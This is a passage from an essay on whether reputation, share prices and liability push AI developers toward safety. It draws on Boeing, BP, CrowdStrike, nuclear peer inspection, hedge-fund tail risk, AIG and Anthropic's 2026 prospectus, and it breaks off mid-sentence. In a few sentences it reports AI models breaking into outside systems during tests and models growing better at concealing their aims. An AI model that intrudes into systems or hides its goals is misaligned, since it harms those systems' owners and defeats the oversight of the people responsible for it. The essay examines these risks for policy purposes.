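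In *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (1989), Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney separated crashes by whether the airline was at fault. The airline's shares fell significantly when it was, but not when it wasn't, so investors did distinguish careless airlines from unlucky ones, at least after a crash. Mitchell and Maloney attributed part of the fall to higher insurance premiums and the rest to lost goodwill.

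*How does the stock market respond to chemical disasters?* (Capelle-Blancard and Laguna, 2010) examines 64 explosions at chemical plants and refineries between 1990 and 2005. The companies lost an average of 1.3% of their market value over two days. Each death or serious injury was associated with a further loss of $164 million, and a toxic release with a further loss of about $1 billion. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so a loss of $164 million per casualty looks like a strong incentive to prevent accidents. But much of that loss may reflect the destroyed equipment and lawsuits that tend to accompany fatal explosions. After a toxic release, shares fell about another 12% over six months, perhaps because investors needed time to work out the legal consequences.

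A fall in share price reflects everything investors expect a company to lose, including repairs, fines and damages. Only the lost business and worse terms from lenders and staff are a loss of reputation. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, separated reputational losses from the other losses for companies that broke environmental laws. The companies' market value fell by about as much as they paid in legal penalties, leaving almost nothing to attribute to reputation. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, confirmed the result and also found no significant reputational penalty in newer data.

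Accounting fraud damages a company's reputation more than pollution does. Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin estimated in 2008 that companies caught falsifying their accounts lost over seven times as much through reputation as through legal penalties. The likely explanation is that fraud hurts investors and business partners, who can then refuse to deal with the company or demand better terms, while pollution mostly hurts strangers. An AI developer should therefore lose a good deal of business if its system corrupts customers' data, but might lose little beyond what courts and governments impose if its system helps to start an epidemic.

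### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had a program called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too steeply upwards. A wrong reading from the sensor could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, which contributed to the crashes of a Lion Air flight on 29 October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

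Airlines know far more about aircraft than most companies know about AI, but before the MAX crashes they rewarded Boeing for low training costs rather than safety. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, Boeing promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if its pilots couldn't switch freely between the MAX and the previous model. Boeing was determined to spare airlines the cost of simulator training, and it left out at least one safety feature that might have made such training necessary. The airlines knew that training would be expensive, but they couldn't see the danger of MCAS, which Boeing had kept out of the pilots' manual.

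Boeing had some warning, because in 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told its customers or the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), about this.

After the first crash, the FAA instructed pilots on how to respond to the fault, then estimated the remaining risk. In an analysis dated 3 December 2018, it predicted as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft if Boeing did not correct the design, according to FlightGlobal. The FAA let the MAX keep flying. *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (AIN, 2019) reports that the agency had concluded that 99 crews in 100 would react correctly within ten seconds. Its administrator, Steve Dickson, later defended the decision, and Aerospace America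 reports that the agency had believed its instructions were sufficient.

The estimate was probably much too low. If each aircraft flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean one per 9,600 aircraft-years. Airlines were flying roughly 350 of the aircraft that winter, so they accumulated only about 90 aircraft-years before the second crash. The FAA's figures imply about a 1% chance of a crash in that time.

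Investors didn't know about the estimate, which became public a year later, but they did know that a new aircraft had crashed and killed 189 people. Boeing's shares nevertheless rose to a peak of $446 on 1 March 2019, nine days before the second crash, according to Zazulia (2019). Boeing had focused attention on the pilots, and in February the FAA's head of aviation safety described the first crash as a one-off and attributed it to poor flying. Customers and investors can't hold a company's design against it while they blame somebody else.

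The second crash removed most of the doubt. Boeing lost almost $27 billion of market value in two days (Fortune, 2019) and nearly $50 billion by mid-July. Garuda, Indonesia's national airline, cancelled the rest of its order for 50 aircraft because, its spokesman said, passengers no longer had confidence in the model (Meyer, 2019). But few airlines could switch suppliers quickly. Boeing and Airbus shared the market for such aircraft almost equally, and Airbus could not build all the aircraft the world would need, Newcastle University (2019) noted.

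By January 2020, Fortune (2020) put the cost of the 737 MAX crisis to Boeing at about $18 billion. Much of this came from the grounding that regulators ordered, because Boeing had to compensate airlines and stop and restart production. The pandemic then hit aviation, and a panel blew off another 737 MAX in flight in 2024, so it is hard to judge the lasting damage of the two crashes from Boeing's later share price. Customers kept buying, and CAPA's *Boeing reports 165 commercial aircraft orders and 46 deliveries for Oct-2026* shows orders still outpacing deliveries.

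### Deepwater Horizon

BP already had a poor safety reputation when the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people and causing the largest marine oil spill in American history. There had been an explosion at its Texas City refinery five years earlier. Even so, BP had written to the US offshore regulator before the spill to argue that the voluntary safety system was adequate and more rules were unnecessary.

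BP's shares lost more than half their value between the Deepwater Horizon explosion in April 2010 and late June. Laguna and Capelle-Blancard, writing in the second week of the spill, noted that the steepest fall so far had come after 28 April, when the authorities declared the spill nationally significant and President Obama said that BP would have to pay for the response and clean-up. Investors seem to have reacted more to the expected expense than to the explosion itself.

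In *Penalties for industrial accidents*, McGuire, Holtmaat and Prakash (2022) estimated how BP's brand would have fared without the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill. They compared it with a weighted average of other brands, mainly Shell, that had followed the same path before 2010. On a scale from −100 to +100, BP's score fell by more than 50 points relative to this average. It regained nearly half of that loss within 18 months, but was still about 15 points behind at the end of 2017.

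The study found no statistically significant effect on BP shareholders' returns over either two or seven years, but this is weaker evidence of a recovery than it sounds. BP's total return was back at its starting level by 2017, while the matched portfolio of other companies had grown by about 200%. The test couldn't rule out chance as the cause of this gap because about a fifth of the comparison companies had diverged as far from their own matched portfolios. A separate calculation gave a loss of about 27% over two years, which was also not statistically significant. Share prices vary so much for other reasons that even a very large penalty can be impossible to detect in one company.

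Legal costs could account for most of BP's loss, whatever its size. The company paid more than $60 billion in fines, settlements and clean-up costs, equal to over a third of its 2009 market value. McGuire and colleagues doubt that share prices alone give oil companies enough reason to be careful.

### CrowdStrike

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many computers by hand. A fault in a widely used AI model could cause the same kind of disruption, because so many customers would be running the same software.

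CrowdStrike's own analysis shows why its clean record did not prevent the failure. Part of the software supplied 20 pieces of data, but a new type of update could require 21. Earlier updates of that type had never used the 21st, so the mismatch had caused no crashes. The July update did use it, and computers that loaded the update crashed. In the notation used earlier, the triggering input had f = 0 until that update and q close to one.

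The CrowdStrike outage was a good test of reputation, since everyone noticed the failure and knew whose it was, and customers could buy rival products. CrowdStrike's shares fell by about 36% in two weeks, from $343 to $218, but were back above $343 within six months. Gross retention, the share of subscription revenue that existing customers keep paying, stayed at about 97%. Replacing security software throughout a large organisation is slow and expensive, and customers may have thought that CrowdStrike would be especially careful afterwards. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion. One customer, Delta Air Lines, put its loss at $500 million and sued, while CrowdStrike argued that its contract capped what it owed.

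After the outage, CrowdStrike began to release such updates in stages, starting with a small group of computers. Software companies had used staged releases for years, and they cost little compared with what CrowdStrike's shareholders lost that July. But the risk of such a loss had not led the company to stage these updates before the outage.

### When one company's disaster hurts its rivals

A disaster at one company can send customers to its rivals or make people distrust the whole industry. McGuire and colleagues found no damage to other oil companies' reputations or returns after Deepwater Horizon. *Stock Market Reactions to Industrial Disasters* (2018), an undergraduate thesis on 58 explosions at American chemical plants, found that competitors' shares fell on average. The harm is likely to spread when outsiders can't tell companies apart, or when they expect new rules for every company.

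Shared reputational harm gives companies a reason to watch each other, but it also weakens each company's incentive to be careful. If a disaster damaged ten developers' reputations equally, the one that caused it would suffer only a tenth of the total damage. After the Bhopal disaster, the American chemical industry adopted a code of good practice called Responsible Care. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members had improved their environmental performance more slowly than other chemical companies. At the time, the programme had no outside inspectors and no real penalties for members who ignored the code.

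The American nuclear industry did much better. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Nobody died, and little radiation escaped, but shares in other utilities with nuclear plants also fell. American utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades, although orders were already declining before the accident. Executives concluded that another accident at any plant could put them all out of business. By the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants.

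Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) uses peer pressure among nuclear utilities. Its teams, which include experts on loan from other utilities, examine and grade each plant roughly every two years. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the utilities' chief executives at a meeting where the worst performers have to face their peers. Emergency reactor shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to about one in the early 1990s, though the drop can't all be credited to INPO because the government tightened its own rules over the same period.

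Embarrassment also had limits. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a damning assessment, and the company's two top executives soon left.

AI developers share only some of the conditions that helped INPO succeed:

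| Condition | American nuclear operators | AI developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared threat | An accident anywhere could close every plant | Plausible, but customers can tell developers apart |
| Little rivalry | Most utilities had local monopolies and could share methods | Developers compete for customers and guard their methods |
| Alarming accident | Three Mile Island | Nothing comparable, although the 2026 test incidents are a start |
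| Mutual inspection | Regular visits and grades | The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded in 2023, shares safety information but doesn't grade members |
| Outside force | The regulator could close a plant | American developers need no operating licence |
| Full membership | Every company with a reactor joined | Foreign developers and people who modify open models can stay out |

Rivalry is probably the hardest of these to change. A utility lost nothing by teaching its neighbour to run a reactor safely, whereas an AI developer that opened its training methods to a competitor's inspectors might lose its lead. Independent inspectors could reduce that risk.

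The nuclear industry was also lucky that the Three Mile Island accident was frightening enough to unite the utilities but killed nobody. A similar AI accident might prompt developers to set up a body like INPO, but the first serious AI accident could be deadly.

### Selling trust to large customers

Defenders of the market can reply that AI developers have reason to take precautions before an accident happens. Much of their revenue comes from large companies, which buy from developers they trust and employ specialists to check what they buy. A developer like Anthropic, which has built its brand on caution, has more to lose than a company that never claimed to be careful. In the terms used earlier, its V is larger, so more precautions are worth paying for.

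Reputation probably does deter failures that hurt the customer and that the customer can test for. For example, a bank can refuse to buy an agent that lacks a spending limit. Large buyers can also ask for staged releases or outside audits, which no individual user could get.

But CrowdStrike and Boeing also depended on the trust of large, expert customers. CrowdStrike's business was protecting computers from disaster, and its customers included more than half of the 500 largest American companies. Neither company's customers insisted on the precaution that would have mattered most. Customers also have little reason to pay for precautions that mainly protect strangers. A bank that buys a coding agent will care whether it might delete the bank's records, but is unlikely to pay extra for a model that is less likely to help someone make a pathogen.

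A company can also protect its reputation by keeping bad news quiet. Boeing did so with its simulator result, and a developer with a worrying private estimate of a failure rate would be tempted to do the same. Anthropic's decision to publish its own intrusions suggests that a company can expect candour to benefit it, or at least not to hurt it too much. But the incentive to be candid weakens as the news gets worse, and a buyer who sees no bad news can't tell whether the company had none or withheld it.

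## Hidden tail risk in finance and in the shares of AI companies

Investors have a better chance than customers of finding out what a company isn't telling them, because they can demand audited accounts and hire analysts to read them. But economists who study fund managers have shown that it is hard for investors to detect when good results come from taking a large risk that rarely goes wrong.

### A fund that nearly always wins

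In *The Hedge Fund Game*, Foster and Young (2007) imagine Oz, a manager with no talent for investing, who opens a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment pool, with $100 million of other people's money. He promises to beat one-year government bonds by at least 10 percentage points a year. He charges the customary fee of 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of any return above what the bonds pay.

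At the start of each year, Oz picks an event with a 10% chance of happening by year's end, such as an unusually large rise in the stock market. He sells contracts that each pay the buyer $1 million if the event happens, at the fair price of $100,000. He puts all the money, including what the buyers paid him, into government bonds that yield 4%, so that he can always pay what he owes. If he sells c contracts, he could owe c million dollars, and he has 100 + 0.1c million to cover them. Setting the two equal gives c ≈ 111.

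In nine years out of ten, the event doesn't happen. The fund then holds $111 million plus interest, or about $115.5 million, a return of 15.5%. Oz takes 4.3% in fees, and his investors' money grows by 11.2%. In the remaining year he pays out $111 million, and his investors are left with about $4.5 million of interest.

Oz has a 59% chance of getting through five years without a crash (0.9⁵). Foster and Young put his expected fees over those years at more than $19 million. He can expect about $4 million in the first year and about as much in each later year, because the fund's 11.2% growth almost exactly offsets the 10% chance of a crash. His investors would have done better with the bonds alone. Since the bets were fair, the fund earns only a little over 4% a year on average before fees, and the fees take nearly all of that.

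Foster and Young doubt that real managers do anything so transparent, but they cite a more realistic version from the economist Andrew Lo. In Lo's example, a manager sells insurance against a fall in American share prices, using contracts that pay out only if the market drops by more than about 7% within one to three months. The contracts usually expire worthless, and the manager keeps the premiums. A 2004 study by Vikas Agarwal and Narayan Naik found that many hedge funds that invest in shares had returns resembling those from selling such contracts. Foster and Young point out that this doesn't prove the managers were doing it deliberately.

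### The theorem behind Oz

The same trick can imitate almost any good record. Let Y be the factor by which the benchmark grows in a year, such as 1.04 for a bond that pays 4%, and let X be the factor by which the manager beats it, so that the fund grows by a factor of X · Y. For a manager without skill, X averages 1 every year, regardless of what happened before. Let x₁, x₂, …, x_T be any yearly targets for X over T years, each at least 1, and let P be their product.

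Foster and Young prove that an unskilled manager can hit every target with probability 1/P. They also prove that if the manager never pays a penalty, his expected fees, as a share of the fund's expected final value, are at least as high as those of a manager who is certain to hit the same targets.

The proof generalises what Oz did. Suppose the fund holds w at the start of year t. The manager sells contracts that pay one unit if some event with probability 1 − 1/x_t happens, and he charges exactly that probability for each. To cover c contracts he needs

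w + c(1 − 1/x_t) = c, so c = x_t · w.

With probability 1/x_t the event doesn't happen, and he ends up with x_t times what he started with, plus whatever the benchmark earned. Otherwise he loses everything. Multiplying the yearly probabilities that the event doesn't happen gives a 1/P chance that it never happens in T years.

He collects the same fees as the skilled manager with probability 1/P and can't lose more than his fees, so he expects to earn at least 1/P of what she does. His fund's expected final value is also 1/P of hers. As a share of the fund's expected final value, his expected fees are therefore at least as large as hers.

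For Oz, each x is 1/0.9, or about 1.11, so P is about 1.69 over five years and 1/P is the same 59% as before. If an investor initially thinks a manager is equally likely to be Oz or a genius with the same returns, five perfect years should raise the probability of genius only to 63%.

Foster and Young worry about how this affects the whole industry. Setting up a fund is cheap and the fees are enormous, so people without skill have a strong incentive to start one, and their funds look good for a long time.

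### Postponed pay and long contracts

Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers*, conclude that neither holding back a manager's bonuses for some years nor clawing them back after a loss will eliminate the problem unless investors can also see the manager's positions and strategies.

Suppose Oz's investors hold back all his fees until the end of the fifth year and cancel them if the fund crashes before then. He would still have a 59% chance of collecting about $27 million, which gives him an expected payout of $16 million. Harsher penalties would deter him more, but they would also fall on honest managers who had bad luck. Foster and Young prove that no pay scheme can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones using only their past returns.

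An investor who could read Oz's contracts would quickly see that Oz might owe $111 million. More complicated positions are harder to judge. In their earlier paper, Foster and Young say it is extremely challenging to design a measure of risk that managers can't evade with derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else.

In *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, Makarov and Plantin (2015) are more hopeful that pay can be designed to discourage gambling. In their model, a manager can gamble in secret to look more skilled than she is. Her best gamble is to sell disaster insurance and add random noise to the proceeds so that investors can't recognise the trade. She is more tempted if she is impatient, or if a better reputation would bring in much more money to manage. "Fallen stars", managers who did well early and then disappointed, are particularly prone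 to gambling.

But Makarov and Plantin also assume that true skill shows in the long run, so gambling can improve a reputation only for a while. They use this to design a contract under which the manager no longer gains from gambling. It postpones her pay to dates that depend on her cumulative performance, and it always promises her at least as much as she could earn by leaving.

The rarer the disaster, the longer the contract has to postpone pay. If every manager in a group made Oz's bets, only 4% would last 30 years without a crash. If the bets lost only once in a hundred years on average, 74% would last that long, and most of them would retire with their pay and reputations intact. Postponed pay can therefore discourage gambles that are likely to fail within a career, but it does much less to discourage a risk of 1% a year, like the hypothetical developer's.

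### AIG and the safest mortgages

The insurer American International Group (AIG) sold contracts similar to Oz's through a unit called AIG Financial Products. These were credit default swaps, which pay the buyer if a bond or similar security fails. By the end of 2007, the unit had insured about $527 billion of debt that almost everyone considered extremely safe, including about $78 billion of securities backed by mortgages and other loans. Its fees were often around a tenth of 1% a year. At that price, an insurer loses money on average if it has to pay in full more than once in a thousand years.

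Joseph Cassano, who ran the unit and earned about $280 million in eight years, told investors in August 2007 that he could hardly imagine a reasonable scenario in which AIG would lose a dollar on these contracts. Thirteen months later, AIG could not meet its buyers' demands for collateral, and the US government had to lend it $85 billion. The government's total commitment eventually reached about $182 billion.

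Oz kept enough money to pay every contract in full, while AIG had set aside very little. AIG's contracts also required it to hand over cash when the insured securities lost value or its own credit rating fell, so it ran out of money before most of the losses it had insured against occurred.

Banks built the securities by pooling thousands of mortgages and dividing the payments into slices, or tranches. The senior tranches looked safe because the junior ones took the first losses, so a senior tranche lost money only if a great many borrowers defaulted. Suppose a senior tranche fails only if mortgages go bad in four different regions, each with a 5% chance. It should fail once in 160,000 cases if the regions are independent, but it could fail once in 20 if house prices fall across the country and all four regions go bad together.

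In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Nate Silver compares the predicted and actual default rates of collateralised debt obligations, which often pooled slices of earlier mortgage pools. The rating agency Standard & Poor's had estimated that one with its top rating had about a 0.12% chance of defaulting within five years. About 28% of them defaulted, more than 200 times the predicted rate.

Some banks paid their bankers in a way that encouraged this. Makarov and Plantin quote UBS's report to shareholders on its mortgage losses, in which the Swiss bank concluded that its pay system had not properly distinguished skilled investing from profits that came from borrowing cheaply. They also cite Viral Acharya and colleagues, who argue that American banks created tail risk by deliberately keeping senior tranches of poor loans.

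### Risks that investors leave out

*Neglected Risks, Financial Innovation, and Financial Fragility* (2012), by Nicola Gennaioli, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, offers an explanation of hidden tail risk that doesn't require deception. In its model, investors want safe assets and judge safety by considering only the most likely outcomes.

Suppose a security pays $100 in a boom or a mild downturn, but only $60 in a severe slump, which has a 2% chance. Its average payoff is $99.20. Investors who leave out the slump will pay $100, so they overpay by only 80 cents. But because they think the security is perfectly safe, they buy it in huge quantities, and banks create more to meet the demand. When bad news reminds them that slumps happen, they all try to sell at once. A small error in the price can therefore lead to a large accumulation of risk.

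Some evidence suggests that people in the mortgage business believed in what they sold. Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong (2014) studied the personal home purchases of managers who worked on mortgage securities. If the managers had known a crash was coming, they should have sold their homes or at least avoided buying. They were no better at this than lawyers, or than analysts who followed other industries, and many bought more property during the boom.

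The theory probably exaggerates how completely investors forgot that a crash was possible. Christopher Foote, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen (2012) describe a 2005 analysis from the investment bank Lehman Brothers that included a "meltdown", in which house prices fell by 5% a year for three years. The analysts realised that this would cause heavy losses on risky mortgages, but they gave the scenario a probability of only 5%. House prices then fell by about twice as much as in the scenario, and the probability seems to have been too low.

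### The price of crash protection

Protection against disaster is expensive in other markets. A put option gives its owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price, so it insures against a fall. Mark Broadie, Mikhail Chernov and Michael Johannes (2009) calculated the returns on puts on the main American share index between 1987 and 2005. On average, buyers lost more than half of what they spent on puts that paid out only if the index fell by more than 6% in a month.

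Buyers may accept such terms because the options pay when everyone else is short of money, which makes each dollar more valuable. They may also have been paying for protection against crashes that could have happened in those years but didn't. Broadie and his colleagues found that even losses this large, over eighteen years in one of the world's busiest markets, don't prove that the options were overpriced, because the returns on insurance against rare events are so noisy.

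On 19 October 1987, American share prices fell by more than 20% in a day. Mark Rubinstein studied option prices before and after the crash, and found that put options protecting against very large falls became especially expensive only afterwards. He suggested that traders had developed "crash-o-phobia". They had known about the crash of 1929, but it seems they didn't price in the risk of another until they had experienced one themselves.

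Joshua Coval, Jakub Jurek and Erik Stafford (2009) compared senior tranches of corporate debt with put options on share prices. Senior tranches lose money only in a severe economic crisis, so holding them is much like selling puts against a very large fall in share prices. They found that investors in the tranches received far less compensation for this risk than sellers of comparable options did. They suggested that these investors relied on credit ratings, which measure how often a security is expected to fail but not how bad economic conditions will be when it does. Pierre Collin-Dufresne, Robert Goldstein and Fan Yang (2012) disputed the size of the gap and found that calibrating the model differently made the two sets of prices roughly consistent.

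So investors can put a substantial price on tail risk, at least when they have seen a similar event before and can trade a standard contract on it. They have not seen a catastrophic AI failure, and they have no standard contract for trading that risk.

### A precaution left out

An AI developer can improve its results the way Oz did, without trading anything. Suppose the made-up developer skips the $1 billion precaution that would halve its yearly chance of a catastrophe. Its profit is then $1 billion higher than a careful rival's, and in 99 years out of 100 nothing goes wrong. Oz charged a fair price for the risk he took, but the developer's $1 billion saving is only a tenth of the expected harm it adds.

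| | Oz | A developer that omits the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in an ordinary year | $11 million from selling contracts | $1 billion saved |
| Chance of disaster in a year | 10% | 1%, instead of 0.5% |
| Chance of five years without one | 59% | 95% |
| Who loses most | Investors who chose the fund | Mostly people outside the company |
| Sign in the accounts | A debt of $111 million if the event happens | None, apart from lower costs |
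| Market price for the risk | The price of the contracts | None |

The developer may do all this unintentionally, because it considered the precaution unnecessary or because nobody there thought of it. Foster and Young note that a manager who wrongly believes in his own skill harms his investors as much as a con artist does. Competition can also favour such managers without anyone planning it. After five years without a crash, Oz's fund has grown from $100 million to $170 million, so managers like him would be more common among large, successful funds than among new ones. Similarly, a developer that saves $1 billion a year on safety can spend it on computing power or lower prices, and grow faster than its careful rival until the disaster happens.

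Foster and Young's remedy is to let outsiders see a manager's positions. A rough equivalent in AI is to let outsiders inspect a developer's safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators in the company. They should be able to notice a missing precaution, but they would find it harder to tell how much risk its absence adds, because no market gives a probability for an AI catastrophe as the options market does for Oz's event. Catastrophe bonds, which lose their value if a specified disaster strikes, do give investors a price for hurricane risk, but hurricanes have a long history to base it on.

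Long contracts like those of Makarov and Plantin would work less well for AI companies. They protect investors from a manager who would otherwise gamble with their money. When an AI company omits a precaution, its shareholders may gain from the gamble too, and would then have no reason to write a contract against it. Executives with a large stake in their company's future may also fail to see the danger. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz (2011) found that banks whose chief executives held more of the bank's shares did no better in the 2008 crisis. Those executives mostly kept their shares and lost heavily on them.

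### Anthropic's prospectus

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Investors had to decide what to pay for shares in a company that was warning them about catastrophe. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), the prospectus says that people inside and outside the company fear that advanced AI without proper safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The prospectus also says that AI systems might take harmful actions on a large scale without human involvement, and that Anthropic's own safeguards are incomplete and could fail.

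Anthropic's list of risks is unusually long. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus. The list includes the four models that broke into outside systems during tests. Anthropic also told investors that its models' abilities may advance faster than the safety measures meant to control them. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company expects it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned, because they have become better at concealing their aims.

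Two of the warnings bear on whether anyone prices the risk. Nolan quotes a warning that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports the other, that Anthropic may delay, restrict or withhold a model that needs more safety testing, and that doing so could hurt its competitive position and customer relations.

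According to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026), Anthropic warns investors that a serious incident involving any advanced AI could harm its business, even if its own models were not to blame.

Readers disagreed about how frank the filing was. Mills called it unusually candid. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought it mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing covers the harm AI could do to Anthropic's shareholders but not to everyone else. He wants the company to publish a separate "Public Risk Statement" to cover the rest.

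Chakravorti's complaint is fair, but a prospectus is meant to inform investors, and it does even that only partly. Companies have a legal reason to list every danger they can think of, since shareholders who lose money may sue over one that was left out. They don't have to say how likely each danger is. Anthropic could have printed the same warnings whether it thought the yearly chance of a catastrophe was one in 100 or one in a million, so the warnings give investors little help in deciding how much less to pay.

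### The offering and the share price

Investors wanted the shares anyway, and on 18 November Anthropic priced them at $83 each, above its planned range of $70 to $78 (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*). The sale was the largest IPO in history. When it closed, Anthropic put the final total at $93.5 billion, plus $26 billion from a private sale to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia (Anthropic, 2026).

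Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading, according to AP's *Anthropic Surges In Market Debut After Biggest IPO On Record* (2026). AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) reports that they fell as low as $73.85 the following week and recovered to $106.45 on 30 November. It links these swings to a general fall in technology shares and to debate about Anthropic's growth, its spending and proposals to slow some AI development. By 4 December, the shares were 45% above the offer price, at about $120, according to Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026).

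The share price is compatible with a wide range of beliefs about the risk of catastrophe, so it doesn't show that investors with so much at stake judged the risk to be small. Nolan notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. An investor who accepted the higher figure and thought the shares would otherwise be worth $111 should pay three quarters of that, or $83, ignoring when the disaster might happen. An investor who saw no risk but expected slower growth might also pay $83. The price moved by more than this $28 difference in less than two weeks.

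The hypothetical developer's 1% yearly chance of losing everything would be even harder to detect from its share price. If investors value a company by dividing its next year's profit by the gap between their required return and its growth rate, and that gap is 4 percentage points, this risk widens the gap to 5 points and lowers the value by a fifth. Expecting growth to be one percentage point slower would lower the value by the same amount, so nobody can tell from the price alone whether investors are accounting for a catastrophe or for slower growth.

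### Losses that shareholders don't bear

Even investors who knew the exact risk would not include all of it in the price, because of limited liability. Shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares but don't owe the company's remaining debts. If the made-up developer is worth $500 billion and a catastrophe would destroy it, its shareholders expect to lose $5 billion a year whether the catastrophe does $2 trillion of harm or $200 trillion.

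A good precaution can therefore lower a company's share price. Suppose a precaution costs the developer $4 billion a year and halves the chance of a catastrophe. This reduces expected annual losses by $2.5 billion for shareholders and by $10 billion for everyone combined. Well-informed investors should pay less for the developer's shares if it announces that it will adopt the precaution, and more if they find out that it has quietly dropped it.

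Large pension funds and index funds are a partial exception, because they own shares in almost every big company. A catastrophe that damaged banks, hospitals and power stations would hurt them through their other holdings, so they might want every AI developer to spend more on safety than its other shareholders would choose. But most of what a catastrophe could destroy, including people's lives, isn't in their portfolios.

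At Anthropic, they would also have limited power to insist. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial interest in Anthropic generally chooses a majority of the board. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This means the directors can legally pay for a precaution that would lower the share price, but it doesn't specify how much they must spend. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety.

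### A hedge that might never pay

In principle, someone who thinks investors have underestimated a danger can profit by betting against them, and the bets should move the price. A few investors did this before 2008 by buying credit default swaps on risky mortgages. One of them, Michael Burry, paid premiums for about two years before the bet succeeded, and some of his investors tried to withdraw their money in the meantime. Anyone who bets on a disaster with a 1% yearly chance should expect to wait a century. Borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of a fall is riskier. An investor who did this with Anthropic's shares at $73.85 would have been down more than 60% within about two weeks.

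The price of a contract also depends on whether the winner could collect. AIG's customers, who had insured themselves against a collapse in mortgages, got their money largely because the government rescued AIG. Suppose a contract pays $100 million if the made-up developer's shares become worthless within a year because of a catastrophe. If the chance of that is 1%, a buyer might pay $1 million for the contract. But if the seller or the exchange would survive only half of such catastrophes, the contract is worth $500,000, and anyone who read its price as a probability would put the risk at 0.5%. The price could also be too high, as it may be for crash protection, if buyers badly need money in the disasters where they can collect it. But nobody would pay for a contract that pays only after human extinction, however likely extinction was.

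Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish suggest a way round this in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2023). People have less reason to save if they expect AI to kill them soon or make them rich soon. Either belief should raise inflation-adjusted interest rates, since lenders would want more in return for waiting. People who expect AI to kill them can act on that belief by spending money now, so nobody has to pay out after the disaster.

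Interest rates are a crude measure of a small risk, however. A 1% yearly chance of extinction should add about one percentage point to rates, and central banks and government borrowing often move them by more than that. A catastrophe that did $2 trillion of harm but left nearly everybody alive would give savers little reason to change their plans, so even a substantial chance of one might have no visible effect on rates.

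## Liability when the harm exceeds what the company can pay

Most people hurt by an AI catastrophe would own no shares in the company that caused it, and many would never have used its products, but they could still sue. A company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has as much reason to prevent that harm as its victims do.

### How liability prices a risk

The economist Steven Shavell (2000, *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*) calls a precaution cost-justified if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Suppose that spending $1 million a year would lower the yearly chance of a $500 million accident from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution would prevent $2.5 million of expected harm a year. A company that has to pay for the accident would save that much in expected damages, so it would take the precaution. If the precaution cost $3 million a year,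 the company would refuse it, and the money would do more good elsewhere.

In general, let x be what the company spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of care, and h the harm. A company that pays for everything chooses x to minimise

x + p(x) · h,

which is also the total cost to society. Courts don't have to know which precautions exist. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, sees this as the main advantage of liability over detailed safety rules. He argues in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), a podcast interview, that AI companies have most of the expertise, so the law should leave it to them to work out how to be safe.

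### The judgment-proof firm

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages it would owe. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed how this weakens its incentives. Somebody with $30,000 has no more reason to avoid a $100,000 judgment than a $30,000 one, because either would take everything. A company with assets y therefore minimises

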